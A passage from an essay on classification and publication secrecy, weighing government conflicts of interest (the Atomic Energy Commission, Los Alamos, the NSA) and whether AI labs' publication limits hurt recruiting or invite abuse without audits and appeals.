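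Government control does not eliminate conflicts of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission decided what KMS Fusion could publish while funding the company's main rival, and Los Alamos managers objected to the message of Doyle's article before anyone classified it. The NSA would also have a conflict, because it breaks codes and might prefer that some weaknesses stay unfixed.

Secrecy can also hurt a company's recruiting, but the job market looks like a weak check on unnecessary secrecy. The data firm Zeki suggested, according to Fortune (2026), that DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have made it less attractive to researchers. But a quarter of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, more than to any other company. Anthropic generally does not publish capabilities research either, so freedom to publish was probably not the main attraction for many of them.

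This objection is the hardest to answer, and it affects which features are worth copying. A company that adopted only guides and reviewers would become more consistent, but it could also use them to make commercial secrecy look like caution. Audits, appeals and a record of reasons would make that harder, but they are also the features a company has the least incentive to adopt and can most easily abandon.
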